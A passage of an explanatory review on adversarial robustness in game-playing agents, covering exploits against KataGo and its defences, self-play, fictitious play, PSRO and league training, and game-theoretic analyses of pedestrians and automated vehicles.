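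People transferred the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the researchers. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, placed on the board before play began. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Their games provide evidence from outside the research group, which, with some changes in membership, ran most of the formal experiments.

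Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the newest network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games without search and in all 50 test games with 32 search visits per move, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and the adversary then won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits per move.

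Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo, for which Wu had added more positions. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo and training the adversary. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In the other, they trained a new Go program from scratch with a different kind of network, a vision transformer.

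The next table shows how each defended program did against an adversary trained to beat it. The last column compares the adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it was built on, with the program's.

| Defended program | Attack | Adversary's wins at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | | | 6% |
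| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last-round adversary | | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 81% | 4% | | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | | | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network was trained more against cyclic attacks than its predecessor but still lost more often. This doesn't show that it is more vulnerable, because the two networks faced different adversaries and each loss rate is only a lower bound on how often the network can be beaten.

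In the *gift attack*, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one back, but here the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The delay lets the adversary revive a dead group. Like the passing attack, this attack depends on a rule, but it is harder to dismiss because KataGo had trained with the rule and receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, and because giving up the stones would have been pointless even without the rule.

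The nine rounds of training made KataGo good at beating adversaries it had already faced. Each new version soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary from the round before, and the final version also beat all the earlier adversaries. Every adversary used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and contents. People find these differences slight and can deal with each ring just as easily, but KataGo had to learn the variations one at a time.

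To test the result properly, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions, starting from a copy of the original adversary saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary rediscovered the attack and won 81% of games against the defended KataGo at 512 visits, well above the level of search that makes KataGo superhuman. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the training did give some protection. But the defended KataGo was also weaker than the undefended original, which won 66% of games between them at 4,096 visits each.

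The transformer's 467% is high because Tseng and colleagues used only 563 GPU-days to train the transformer, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. Most of the adversary's compute went into its original training against KataGo, and adapting it to the transformer took about 400 GPU-days more. The transformer is also a weaker player than KataGo, though it reached roughly the level of top humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

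### Why the ring is so hard to learn

The transformer was a test of Wu's suggestion that a convolutional network, such as KataGo's, might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that the method might fail on larger groups. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, while a transformer lets every part of the board influence every other part directly. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports in its discussion that an earlier attempt using convolutional networks with larger patches brought no improvement, though those networks were trained on old KataGo games, which may have passed on the flaw.

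The transformer was vulnerable too, so convolutions can't be the whole cause. It lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never played it. The network type may still matter somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutions with a transformer, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

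Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in those games but fails in positions they don't cover. Wu gives a similar account in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study. Rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo has little data about them. They also come in an enormous number of varieties, depending on the size of the ring, the space inside it, and how many empty points each group has left. An adversary's search will end once it finds one or two varieties that work. That would explain why nine rounds of training fixed nine weaknesses but left others.

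This is plausible but not established. The transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of self-play from that of some limitation all such networks share. Testing the idea would require a strong Go program trained another way, such as against the varied populations of opponents described in the next section.

Wu thinks the gift attack has a different cause. The same arrangement of stones often occurs in normal games, where the ban on repeated positions rarely matters. The network's predictions for these positions didn't change when he changed the rule.

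KataGo itself began using transformers in its practice games in late August 2026, according to its training site, which describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. The announcements don't mention cyclic attacks, and nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks yet. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would be safe, but their result is a good reason to test the new networks before assuming the change has removed the flaw.

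### Does more search remove the flaw?

More search helped the attacked network in every case the researchers tested. Giving the December 2023 network sixteen times as many visits cut the cyclic adversary's win rate from 65% to 27%. *Adversarial policies in Go* also notes that one attack on that network is difficult for people to learn to copy by hand, and takes more precision as the network searches more.

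How much search helps depends on the attack. Wu points out that the gift attack exploits an error only two or three moves deep, so search soon finds the bad result. In a cyclic attack, the capture may be dozens of moves away when KataGo makes its decisive mistake. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions where it stops, and nearly all of those evaluations are wrong.

Tseng and colleagues compare these declines with matches between KataGo and a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. Extra visits quickly make KataGo the stronger player in those matches but help much more slowly against the best cyclic adversaries, so correcting this mistake through search takes a lot of computation. More search would be a reasonable defence for someone with enough time, although the May 2024 network still lost more than half its games at 65,536 visits.

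### Is access to a frozen copy realistic?

Gleave and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the victim doesn't change during the attack, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. The assumption clearly holds for an open-source program like KataGo, since an attacker can download a copy and train against it. A company that sells access to a program could hide the network's move probabilities and limit the number of games, which would prevent attackers from training an adversary the way Wang and colleagues did.

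Lim and Soh found that an adversary developed against one agent can work against others, and Pelrine beat a bot run by strangers after studying games against a different copy. The low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that an automatic adversary transfers badly between Go programs unless it can adapt. The human results suggest that a person who understands the attack can adapt it themselves.

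Regular updates give some protection. The original adversary was almost useless against KataGo's May 2023 network, and an attacker had to train it further to make it effective again. Tseng and colleagues propose going further by updating the program while an adversary is still learning to beat it, so that the adversary would no longer be training against a fixed opponent.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

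In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. He had studied the program for months and started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two.

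Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had won while giving KataGo nine stones. The versions of KataGo and the amounts of search differed, so one can't simply add the handicaps. But a difference that large makes it hard to treat strength in ordinary games as a guide to how a program does against someone who knows its weakness.

The cyclic adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats a program that beats every professional. It was reasonable to expect such a strong program to have few opponents like this. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument that cycles like rock-paper-scissors become less common in real games as players improve.

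Average strength still matters, though. In chess, the adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained could beat an early copy of AlphaZero but not the more experienced ones. KataGo's defences have increased the compute that new attacks need for each percentage point of win rate, and Wang and colleagues think much more defensive training might make attacks impractical. The known compute figures are upper limits on what an attack needs, however, because somebody may find a more efficient method.

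Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on the resources an attack requires. An observer who knows everything about a game can hand a few of the program's decisions to an ordinary player. The program is not *human-robust* if that player, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. All the defended programs fail this test, since an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring.

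Researchers who accept these results still disagree about how far they apply beyond Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust program, because attackers can only make legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and the game doesn't force a choice between playing well and playing safely. Their nine-round version of KataGo, however, became weaker as it became safer. This may be due to limited training rather than a conflict within the game, but anyone using the method would face this loss of strength. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, so ways to generate varied attacks with less computation might help the defender most.

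## Training agents to be harder to exploit

In self-play, an agent always has an opponent of about its own strength, which is how programs like KataGo became superhuman. But the agent plays against no one else, so two agents that train together can become good at countering each other while getting worse against other opponents.

### When two agents adapt only to each other

In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) recorded this failure in a small game. Two agents move simultaneously around a 10-by-10 grid and paint the tiles they stand on. An agent can also spend a step locking its tile so that the opponent can't repaint it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two separate networks against each other with PPO and tested one against a player that moves at random.

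The agent beat the random player 73.5% of the time after 8,000 games but only 21.6% of the time after 12,000. The win rate between the two learners stayed near 50% throughout, so it did not reveal this decline. A high win rate in self-play can also be misleading. In a run without rescaled network inputs, one agent won 97 to 100% of recent games against its training partner but only 12.6% against the random player.

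The collapsed pair can't be a Nash equilibrium of the game itself, though Singh describes it as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy would at least break even against any opponent, including one that moves at random.

As a remedy, Singh replaced the training partner with the random player in 20% of games. Ten runs then won an average of 77.1% of their games against random play, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. This change takes almost no extra effort, but it made the random player a training opponent, so the result doesn't show that the agents could handle unfamiliar ones. The collapse from 73.5% to 21.6% comes from a single run, so it's unclear how often it happens.

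### Responding to the average of past policies

An agent that always trains against its latest opponent can go round in circles, like the players who keep switching to best responses in rock-paper-scissors. *Fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, trains each new response against the average of all earlier policies instead. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, give the update, which for a symmetric game with one shared average reads

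$$\pi_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_k).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the average policy after $k$ steps and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_k)$ is a best response to it. If the first policy in rock-paper-scissors is rock, the first response is paper, so the average becomes half rock and half paper. Paper is still the best response, so the average becomes one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Scissors now does as well as paper. If the agent switches whenever another throw ties with its current one, it adds scissors three times, and the average after six steps is 1/6 rock, 1/3 paper and 1/2 scissors.

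That average has an exploitability of 1/6, and with the same rule for ties the exploitability after $n$ steps is always $1/n$. But the newest response is always a single throw, which has an exploitability of 1. Both sides are playing follow-the-leader, a strategy that an adversary can beat nearly every round. Only the average's exploitability approaches zero, so the finished agent has to play the average. With neural networks, developers can approximate the average by keeping old copies of the network and drawing one at random before each game.

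### Adding best responses to a pool

Fictitious play gives an early, clumsy policy as much weight as a recent one. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, chooses the weights by solving a smaller game. In a symmetric game, the loop runs as follows:

1. Play every policy in the pool against every other and record the average payoffs.
2. Find an equilibrium of the game in which each player may only choose a policy from the pool.
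3. Freeze that mixture and train a best response to it.
4. Add the response to the pool and repeat, stopping when a new response gains nothing.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from a pool that contains only rock, the loop finishes in three rounds:

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium within the pool | Best response | What the response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
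| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | Any throw | 0 |

In round 2, the pool contains rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so the pool's equilibrium always plays paper. This is as exploitable as the round 1 mixture because scissors always beats it, although scissors would lose to the rock player still in the pool. Exploitability falls from 1 to 0 only when scissors, the last missing policy, is added.

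Larger games can have the same problem. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the responses as programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors. The paper suggests that the pool's equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest counter-policy, so that the next program beats that policy but does badly against the rest of the pool.

### Leagues with dedicated exploiters

*League training* makes an agent practise against the whole pool and adds agents that specialise in finding weaknesses. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes the aim as beating everyone in the population, rather than only the policies that an equilibrium selects. DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, its 2019 program for StarCraft II. According to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), self-play alone did not produce strong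 agents in that game, but AlphaStar's main agents reached grandmaster level.

AlphaStar's league had three kinds of agent:

- *Main agents* are the ones the developers intend to use. They play themselves and every other member of the league, past and present.
- *Main exploiters* train to beat the main agents.
- *League exploiters* train against the whole league and look for weaknesses that its members share.

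Main agents play difficult opponents more often. One simple rule is to choose each opponent in proportion to the share of games the agent loses to it. An agent that loses to one opponent 10% of the time and to another 50% of the time would then play the second five times as often as the first.

According to *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), the main exploiters play only against the latest main agent, but according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), they also play against its earlier versions. Copies of the exploiters join the league, so the main agents have to learn to beat them. The exploiters then restart from a network trained to imitate human players, which keeps their attacks varied.

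*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that having three types of agent greatly increases the computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open reimplementation of AlphaStar, reports that a single training period for the exploiters would take its team more than ten days at AlphaStar's number of steps.

### Fighting games

In the Princeton doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) compared these methods in Street Fighter II, with the character Ryu on both sides. Every method started from a network trained against the hardest built-in Ryu. Ding then froze each method's highest-rated agent for each side of the screen and trained a PPO adversary against it until the adversary stopped improving. The win rates are averages over three runs, and each pair of figures gives the left-hand agent first.

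| Training method | Training steps, millions | Elo rating | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | | | 99%, 99% |
| Two agents against each other | 46, 46 | 1082, 1164 | 96%, 91% |
| Same, with one learning much more slowly | 51, 46 | 1080, 919 | 96%, 90% |
| Fictitious play | 262, 244 | 1079, 1150 | 100%, 95% |
| PSRO | 176, 161 | 1262, 1517 | 97%, 88% |
| League | 647, 630 | 1682, 1503 | 94%, 94% |

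The league produced much stronger players for ordinary matches. Judging by the ratings, its left-hand agent would win about 95% of matches against the right-hand agent from plain co-training, in which two agents train only against each other. Yet trained adversaries beat both methods' agents almost equally often, and co-training took only a fourteenth of the steps. Ding concludes that methods such as the league and PSRO can make agents more robust. They did slightly better than training against the built-in opponent alone, which leaves agents overfitted to one script. Human players could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently, for example by blocking and kicking low at the right moment.

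Win rates this close to 100% make it hard to tell the methods apart. The number of steps each adversary needed would be more informative. The test also used only one agent from each pool, although fictitious play and PSRO are supposed to get their protection from the mixture of agents. This is like training on all three throws in rock-paper-scissors and then testing only the player that throws rock.

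In other experiments, Ding did test the mixtures. In two small, randomly generated games, a trained adversary won 0.448 and 1.239 against agents trained by plain self-play. It won less against agents trained by fictitious play (0.379 and 0.694) and least against those trained by PSRO (0.134 and 0.569). The benefit was less consistent in six video games. Compared with its results against plain self-play, the adversary won less against PSRO in four of those games and less against fictitious play in three.

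In one of the six, Atari Boxing, plain self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner. Hiding was not a bad policy in ordinary matches, because an average opponent might never find the agent. But an adversary that learned to reach the corner won heavily.

### A free-rider that ignores punishment

League training looks more effective in *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), though it doesn't account for all of the improvement. In the paper's game, six agents share a resource for 100 steps. At each step, every agent either claims the next unit or yields. A sole claimer gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, it goes to whoever has the least so far.

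Agents trained only with fair partners, using a standard fairness objective, learned to always yield, so a free-rider that joined them could take everything. The poorest cooperator can resist by claiming the resource too. It then gets $(1-c)/2$ instead of nothing, and the free-rider gets the same amount instead of 1. But claiming when there is no free-rider wastes the resource, so the cooperators have to infer from the others' behaviour whether one is present.

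In Savcı's league, the cooperators trained against a growing pool of frozen free-riders, each having learned a best response to an earlier version of the team. Savcı then froze the cooperators and trained a new free-rider against them. The table gives the free-rider's share of everything delivered, divided by a fair share of one-sixth. A score of 1 is fair, and 6 means the free-rider took everything.

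| Share wasted when contested | Comparison team, trained free-rider | League team, trained free-rider | League team, committed free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 70% | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

Savcı calls the comparison method "vanilla co-training", but its free-rider was a fixed script that claimed every unit. When the cooperators trained alongside one free-rider that was also learning, they did about as well as with the league at the two waste levels Savcı tested, 30% and 50%. The improvement seems to come from training against an adversary that learns, and keeping a pool of earlier adversaries added little detectable benefit.

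The last column, which comes from separate training runs, shows what happened when the free-rider claimed every unit however the cooperators responded. The trained free-rider had learned to avoid punishment. With 50% or 90% waste, it claimed almost nothing for the first three-quarters of the game, then claimed about 65% of the time in the last quarter, when the cooperators had little time left to retaliate. A free-rider that always claims ignores the threat of retaliation, and at 90% waste a cooperator gets only 0.05 units for contesting a claim. Savcı therefore describes the league's effect as deterrence rather than immunity.

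The committed free-rider's larger share doesn't mean it earned more, because contested units shrink the total. At 90% waste, the trained free-rider received about 20% of 96 units, or 19 units. The committed one took about 65% of the total, so it earned more only if the team and the free-rider together received more than 29 units. If it did, the trained free-rider had missed a better reply. Otherwise, the trained one may have served its own interests well, but testing the team only against it would still not have shown how badly a less selfish free-rider could hurt the team.

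It would be useful to test the comparison team against the committed free-rider too. That team had practised against this behaviour, so it might resist it better than the league team.

### Strong Pokémon agents that always lose

Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, found no such protection in competitive Pokémon. Each player brings a team of six creatures to a battle and uses four of them, two at a time. Both players choose their moves at the same time, and chance affects the results. The strongest agents began by imitating human players and then trained with self-play, fictitious play or double oracle, an earlier method that PSRO builds on.

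Angliss and colleagues trained agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams and picked the highest-rated agent for each set. Two of the four came from fictitious play, one from self-play and one from double oracle. The researchers then trained an adversary against each agent, starting from the network that imitated people so that the adversary would have some early wins to learn from. After 3 million steps, all four adversaries were winning about 100% of their games.

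The best single-team agent won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games.

The matches between agents also show a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. With one team, the fictitious-play agent beat the agent that started by imitating people and then used fictitious play, by 83 games to 17. The imitation-started agent beat the double-oracle agent by the same score, and the double-oracle agent beat the fictitious-play agent by 62 to 38. For fictitious play, Angliss and colleagues used the final response as the finished agent. The theoretical guarantee of safety applies to the average, which is a mixture of the responses, so the result is evidence against deploying the final response and weaker evidence about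 the mixture. Testing the mixture would mean having the agent draw a policy from the pool before each game and training the adversary against that agent.

The contrast with the resource game is less surprising given how much smaller that game is. A free-rider there has two actions and can do little except choose when to claim. A Pokémon player has far more ways to attack, and the pool contains responses to only a few of them.

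### What a finite pool leaves uncovered

*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) separates exploitability into what the policies in the pool can win and what undiscovered policies could add. For a single policy $x$ in a symmetric zero-sum game, with $\Pi$ for the pool, this becomes

$$\max_s u(s,x) = \underbrace{\max_{s \in \Pi} u(s,x)}_{\text{within the pool}} + \underbrace{\max_s u(s,x) - \max_{s \in \Pi} u(s,x)}_{\text{not yet discovered}}.$$

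In round 2 of the rock-paper-scissors example, the policy always plays paper and the pool holds rock and paper. Neither can beat paper, so the first part is 0. The second part is 1 because scissors is missing from the pool. Developers can estimate the first part by playing matches within the pool. The second part requires finding the best response among all strategies in the game, which nobody can compute for a large game. This limit affected KataGo's defensive training. After nine rounds, the final program beat every earlier adversary but then lost to a new one.

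The method used to train responses can also leave agents with weaknesses that the exploitability measure misses. In a simulated car race, Karthikeyan and Pant ran fictitious play with several learning methods. With two standard methods, measured exploitability became low, yet some agents drove in loops and others left the track. The measure depends on finding good responses, so a method that can't learn to race well may also fail to find a response that beats a bad racer.

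Karthikeyan and Pant got better results with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps. It can choose to pass on the left or the right, while simpler networks tend to settle on one. With three to five unfamiliar cars on the track, their agent crashed in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 for another diffusion-based method trained with the same loop. A bigger pool of opponents doesn't necessarily help if they are poorly trained, and Karthikeyan and Pant note that with a limited budget, each extra opponent leaves less practice for the others.

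### Randomising and staying close to a reference

An agent can also try to learn an equilibrium strategy without a pool of opponents. One of Ding's methods, Nash-DQN, estimates what every pair of actions would earn in the current situation. It then finds the equilibrium of the small game these estimates define and draws an action from the resulting probabilities. In the two random games, the adversary won 0.096 and 0.017 against Nash-DQN, less than against any of the pool-based methods. In Boxing, the adversary lost by about 90 points, but this result doesn't measure exploitability. The game is symmetric, so a copy of Nash-DQN would have broken even, and the loss shows only that the adversary failed to learn a good reply.

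*Regularisation* penalises an agent for moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If action $a$ earns $Q(a)$ on average and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, a common version gives the reply

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\eta}.$$

Against the rock-heavy player from the first section, with an even mixture as the reference and $\eta = 1$, the regularised reply is 33% rock, 42% paper and 25% scissors. It wins 0.04 a round, compared with 0.25 for always playing paper, but its exploitability is 0.09 instead of 1. If two players keep replying to each other's latest policy in this way, each reply brings them about 40% closer to the equilibrium, whereas unrestricted best responses would cycle forever.

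In most games, the reference is not an equilibrium, so the penalty pulls the result away from one. Regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, deals with this by letting play settle, making the result the new reference, and repeating. Dewey and colleagues used this method to train Solly, their Liar's Poker program, and their adversaries won much less from later versions than from an early one. All of those versions trained with R-NaD, so the drop doesn't show how much of the improvement came from regularisation rather than more training.

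Equilibrium play wins less from weak opponents than it could, as the poker tests by Li and Huang showed. Developers can train an agent to win more from such opponents by changing what it practises against. Murgoci and colleagues trained one agent partly against faulty scripted players and another on their league alone. The first took a larger share of the possible winnings, and its lead was greatest against moderately exploitable opponents.

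How much safety an agent has to give up to exploit an opponent depends on the opponent. Li and Huang calculated the tradeoff for restricted responses built on a perfect model of the opponent. Against one player that called far too often, such a response could win 46% of what a full best response would win, with 6% of the exploitability. Within the same safety limit, it could win almost nothing against a player with milder faults.

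## Road users who exploit vehicles that always yield

A pedestrian who steps in front of an automated car usually wants to cross the road sooner and does not want a crash, whereas testers train simulated vehicles to make a car fail. If the car brakes in time, the pedestrian saves a few seconds and the passengers lose a few, but a crash would be far worse for everyone. In this general-sum game, the pedestrian's best response to the car's policy is the one that saves the most time at an acceptable risk, not the one that does the car the most harm.

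### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse how pedestrians and automated vehicles would interact. Millard-Ball's summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), compares a crosswalk to Chicken.

Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing at the same moment. Giving way delays either of them by 5 seconds, and each would accept a delay of 1,000,000 seconds, nearly 12 days, to avoid a collision. The table lists the payoffs in seconds, with the pedestrian's first.

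| | Car yields | Car holds its course |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | 0, −5 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

Against a car that is certain to yield, going costs nothing and waiting costs 5 seconds, so the best response is always to go. If the car holds its course with probability $q$, going costs an average of $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ seconds. The pedestrian should go only if

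$$q < \frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

A chance above 5 in a million that the car won't stop is enough to make waiting the better choice.

Millard-Ball observes that pedestrians on most streets give way even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car follows the law and has no such driver, so anyone who leaves it enough room to brake can cross safely. For the same reason, cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and automated cars could cut in front of one another.

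This thought experiment assumes that people know how the car will behave. They couldn't learn this from experience alone, because to be 95% sure that a car fails to stop fewer than 5 times in a million encounters, someone would have to watch about 600,000 encounters without a failure. In practice, people probably rely on what they have heard about automated cars and on seeing the car slow down before they commit themselves.

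A car that always yields and a pedestrian who always goes are in Nash equilibrium. The pedestrian has nothing to gain by waiting, and the car would cause a collision by holding its course. NashConv is therefore zero, although the car loses 5 seconds every time. The car would do better in the other deterministic equilibrium, where it goes and the pedestrian waits. To get there, it has to change what pedestrians expect, which it can't do by changing its own behaviour just once.

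### When the car stops moving

A 5-second delay for one pedestrian hardly matters, but the delays add up in a crowd. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*, a robot is so cautious around people that it makes little or no progress.

A standard formula from traffic engineering shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that pedestrians arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, that each one walks straight across, and that the car needs a gap of $T$ seconds between arrivals to get through. Its average wait is

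$$\frac{e^{\lambda T} - 1 - \lambda T}{\lambda}.$$

A car that needs a 5-second gap waits an average of 1.5 seconds if someone arrives every 10 seconds on average. The wait rises to 17 seconds with an arrival every 2 seconds and to 142 seconds with one every second, so a policy that works well on a quiet street can be nearly useless outside a railway station.

### Sequential Chicken

A real encounter lasts several seconds, and each side can watch the other before committing. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, model this as *Sequential Chicken*, a series of small games. The car and the pedestrian approach a crossing point at right angles, along paths divided into squares. On every turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Each wants to get through quickly, but if they are both in the last two squares before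 the crossing at the same time, both receive a collision penalty.

Let $V(y,x,t)$ be the pair of payoffs that the players can expect when the car is $y$ squares away and the pedestrian $x$ squares away on turn $t$. Then

$$V(y,x,t) = \mathrm{Eq}\big[\,V(y-a,\;x-b,\;t+1)\,\big]_{a,b \,\in\, \{1,2\}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of squares that the car and the pedestrian move on this turn. The four combinations make up a small game, and $\mathrm{Eq}$ stands for the players' expected payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of that game. A program solves the small games nearest the crossing first and works backwards.

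Take the state in which both are three squares away, with turns of one second and a collision cost of 100 seconds. If both go fast, they collide. If both go slow, they are each two squares away, and any move from there also leads to a collision. They are safe only if exactly one of them slows down, which costs that player one second. Let $p$ be the probability that each one slows. In the equilibrium where both randomise, slowing and going fast must cost the same on average:

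$$100p + (1-p) = 100(1-p).$$

This gives $p = 99/199$, or just under one half. The players collide about half the time, so each loses about 50 seconds on average in this state. Two fast moves from five squares away lead to this state, so both players have a strong reason to settle who yields earlier.

According to the model's developers, the probability of yielding starts low and rises towards one half as the players get closer. Once one player slows and the other doesn't, they have settled who goes first. But there is always some chance that neither gives way in time, and Fox and colleagues show that optimal play must leave a collision possible when the players can signal only by moving.

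That conclusion depends on neither player having priority. In the one-shot game, a rule that either pedestrians or cars always go first leads to an equilibrium without collisions. The collisions result from having no such rule, so they don't show that every crossing needs a dangerous car.

### The first test with a real vehicle

The model requires a value for how much people want to avoid a collision. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reviews several attempts to measure it. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, they behaved as if avoiding a collision was worth only about 3 seconds of their time. When a simulated car approached people in virtual reality, the best-fitting value was close to infinite.

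Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, were the first to test the model with a real automated vehicle, a small one-seater called OpenPodcar2. They asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each. Whenever the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet, the vehicle's controller played Sequential Chicken, choosing between full and half speed every half second. The controller never brought the vehicle to a complete stop, and it treated a collision as equivalent to a 100-second delay.

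Soni and Fox kept the 572 of 5,773 recorded data points in which the vehicle and the pedestrian were in conflict. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. Pedestrians rarely yielded at 4 metres but had nearly always yielded by the time they were close, much as the model predicts. The model fit best when it treated a collision as equivalent to a 3-second delay.

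A collision penalty of 3 seconds can't describe how people behave in traffic. In the one-shot game above, someone who considered a collision as bad as losing 3 seconds would step out to save 5 seconds even if the car were certain to hit them. Several features of the experiment help explain the low figure. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres a second, about a seventh of normal walking pace, so a bump would probably have done no harm. The pedestrians had to take small steps, one foot per tile, which slowed them to about 0.4 metres a second. The model also counts a near miss in the same square as a collision, so the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close.

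A safety operator also sat in the vehicle, holding down a switch that cut the power when released. The operator was needed because the researchers had removed pedestrians from the images the vehicle used to detect obstacles. The operator released the switch three times to avoid hitting someone. All the people involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator, who always yielded, and would have been less aggressive otherwise.

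The experiment's procedure also affected the 57% success rate. After each crossing, the operator moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost. This produced many close contests but pushed the results towards an even split.

The experiment shows that people slow down for a vehicle that may not yield, and roughly where they do so. Its most important limitation for the freezing problem is that it had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show how much time the vehicle gained by being less predictable. The fitted cost matches the earlier laboratory figure and is far from the virtual-reality one, so the experiment doesn't confirm the virtual-reality results, as Soni and Fox suggest it does.

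### Punishing drivers who push in

A car that meets the same person repeatedly can yield today and retaliate tomorrow. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the researchers looked for the cheapest retaliation that would still work. If $A$ is the car and $B$ the other driver, a *Stackelberg punishment* is the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \le \theta.$$

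Here $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two payoffs, $M(\pi_A)$ is the other driver's best response, and $\theta$ is the cap on that driver's payoff. Without the cap, this problem defines the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by announcing its policy first. The cap makes the car lower the other driver's payoff, but only as much as necessary, and the car otherwise maximizes its own payoff.

Cooper and colleagues tested the idea in an online game. A person and a virtual automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents a round minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to get across.

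For the 18 people in the control group, the car always backed off the bridge if they drove onto it. For the 37 in the experimental group, it did the same until a driver took its right of way, then punished that driver in the next round by crawling onto the bridge and blocking it for 18 seconds, so that the driver could earn no more than 2 cents. If the driver behaved in that round, the car went back to cooperating, as in tit-for-tat.

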